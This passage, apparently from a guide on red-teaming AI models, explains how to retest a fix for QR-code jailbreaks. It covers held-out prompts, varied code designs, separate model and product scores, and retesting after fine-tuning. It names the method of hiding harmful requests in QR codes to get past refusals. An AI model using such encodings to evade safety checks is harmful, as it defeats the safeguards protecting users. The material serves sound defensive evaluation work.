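Only the second row shows a successful fix. The third would look best to a tester who sent only harmful codes. In the fourth, the developer may have started shrinking uploaded images so that the model can't read the codes, and the problem will return as soon as it can. In the last row, the refusal gap falls from 11 points to 1, although the model is no safer with QR codes and much less safe with text.

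Retesting only the requests a model failed to refuse the first time exaggerates the improvement, because its answers vary between tries. If a model helps on a random 10% of tries, about nine in ten of the failures will disappear in the second test even if the model hasn't changed. OpenAI warns of a related problem in its jailbreak tests for GPT-6 Astra, which used prompts written to defeat earlier models, so those models were bound to score worse.

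The red team also needs requests that the developer didn't use in training, since a model may have learned to refuse particular sentences. The new requests should cover new subjects too, because the gap in the Asimov-2.0 results was still 11 points after it had closed elsewhere. For Astra, half of the prompts in each fixed jailbreak test came from an attacking model that OpenAI hadn't used to generate training data.

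For QR codes, the new set should vary the size, colours and error correction as well as the text. A model trained only on PyRIT's small black-and-white codes might learn to refuse any code that looks like them. Such details can affect refusals. *The Uncontrolled Variable* cites an experiment on physical safety in which marking part of a picture with a red circle produced refusals 73.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for a white circle in the same place. Harmless codes with the same range of designs show whether the model is reacting to the design or the request.

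Finally, the red team scores the model alone and the full product separately. If the developer adds a decoder and a text filter that blocks 80% of the attacks that would have succeeded, the product's attack success rate for QR codes falls from 15% to 3%, while the model's stays at 15%. OpenAI ran its main safety tests on Astra without the product's safeguards, to make sure the model's own behaviour was safe enough.

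Later training can also undo a fix to the model. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found that further training on harmless data can suppress an audio model's refusals even when the model can still detect harm. The red team therefore has to repeat the test after later updates, including those unrelated to safety, and check whether the model refuses harmful requests, not just whether it recognises them.
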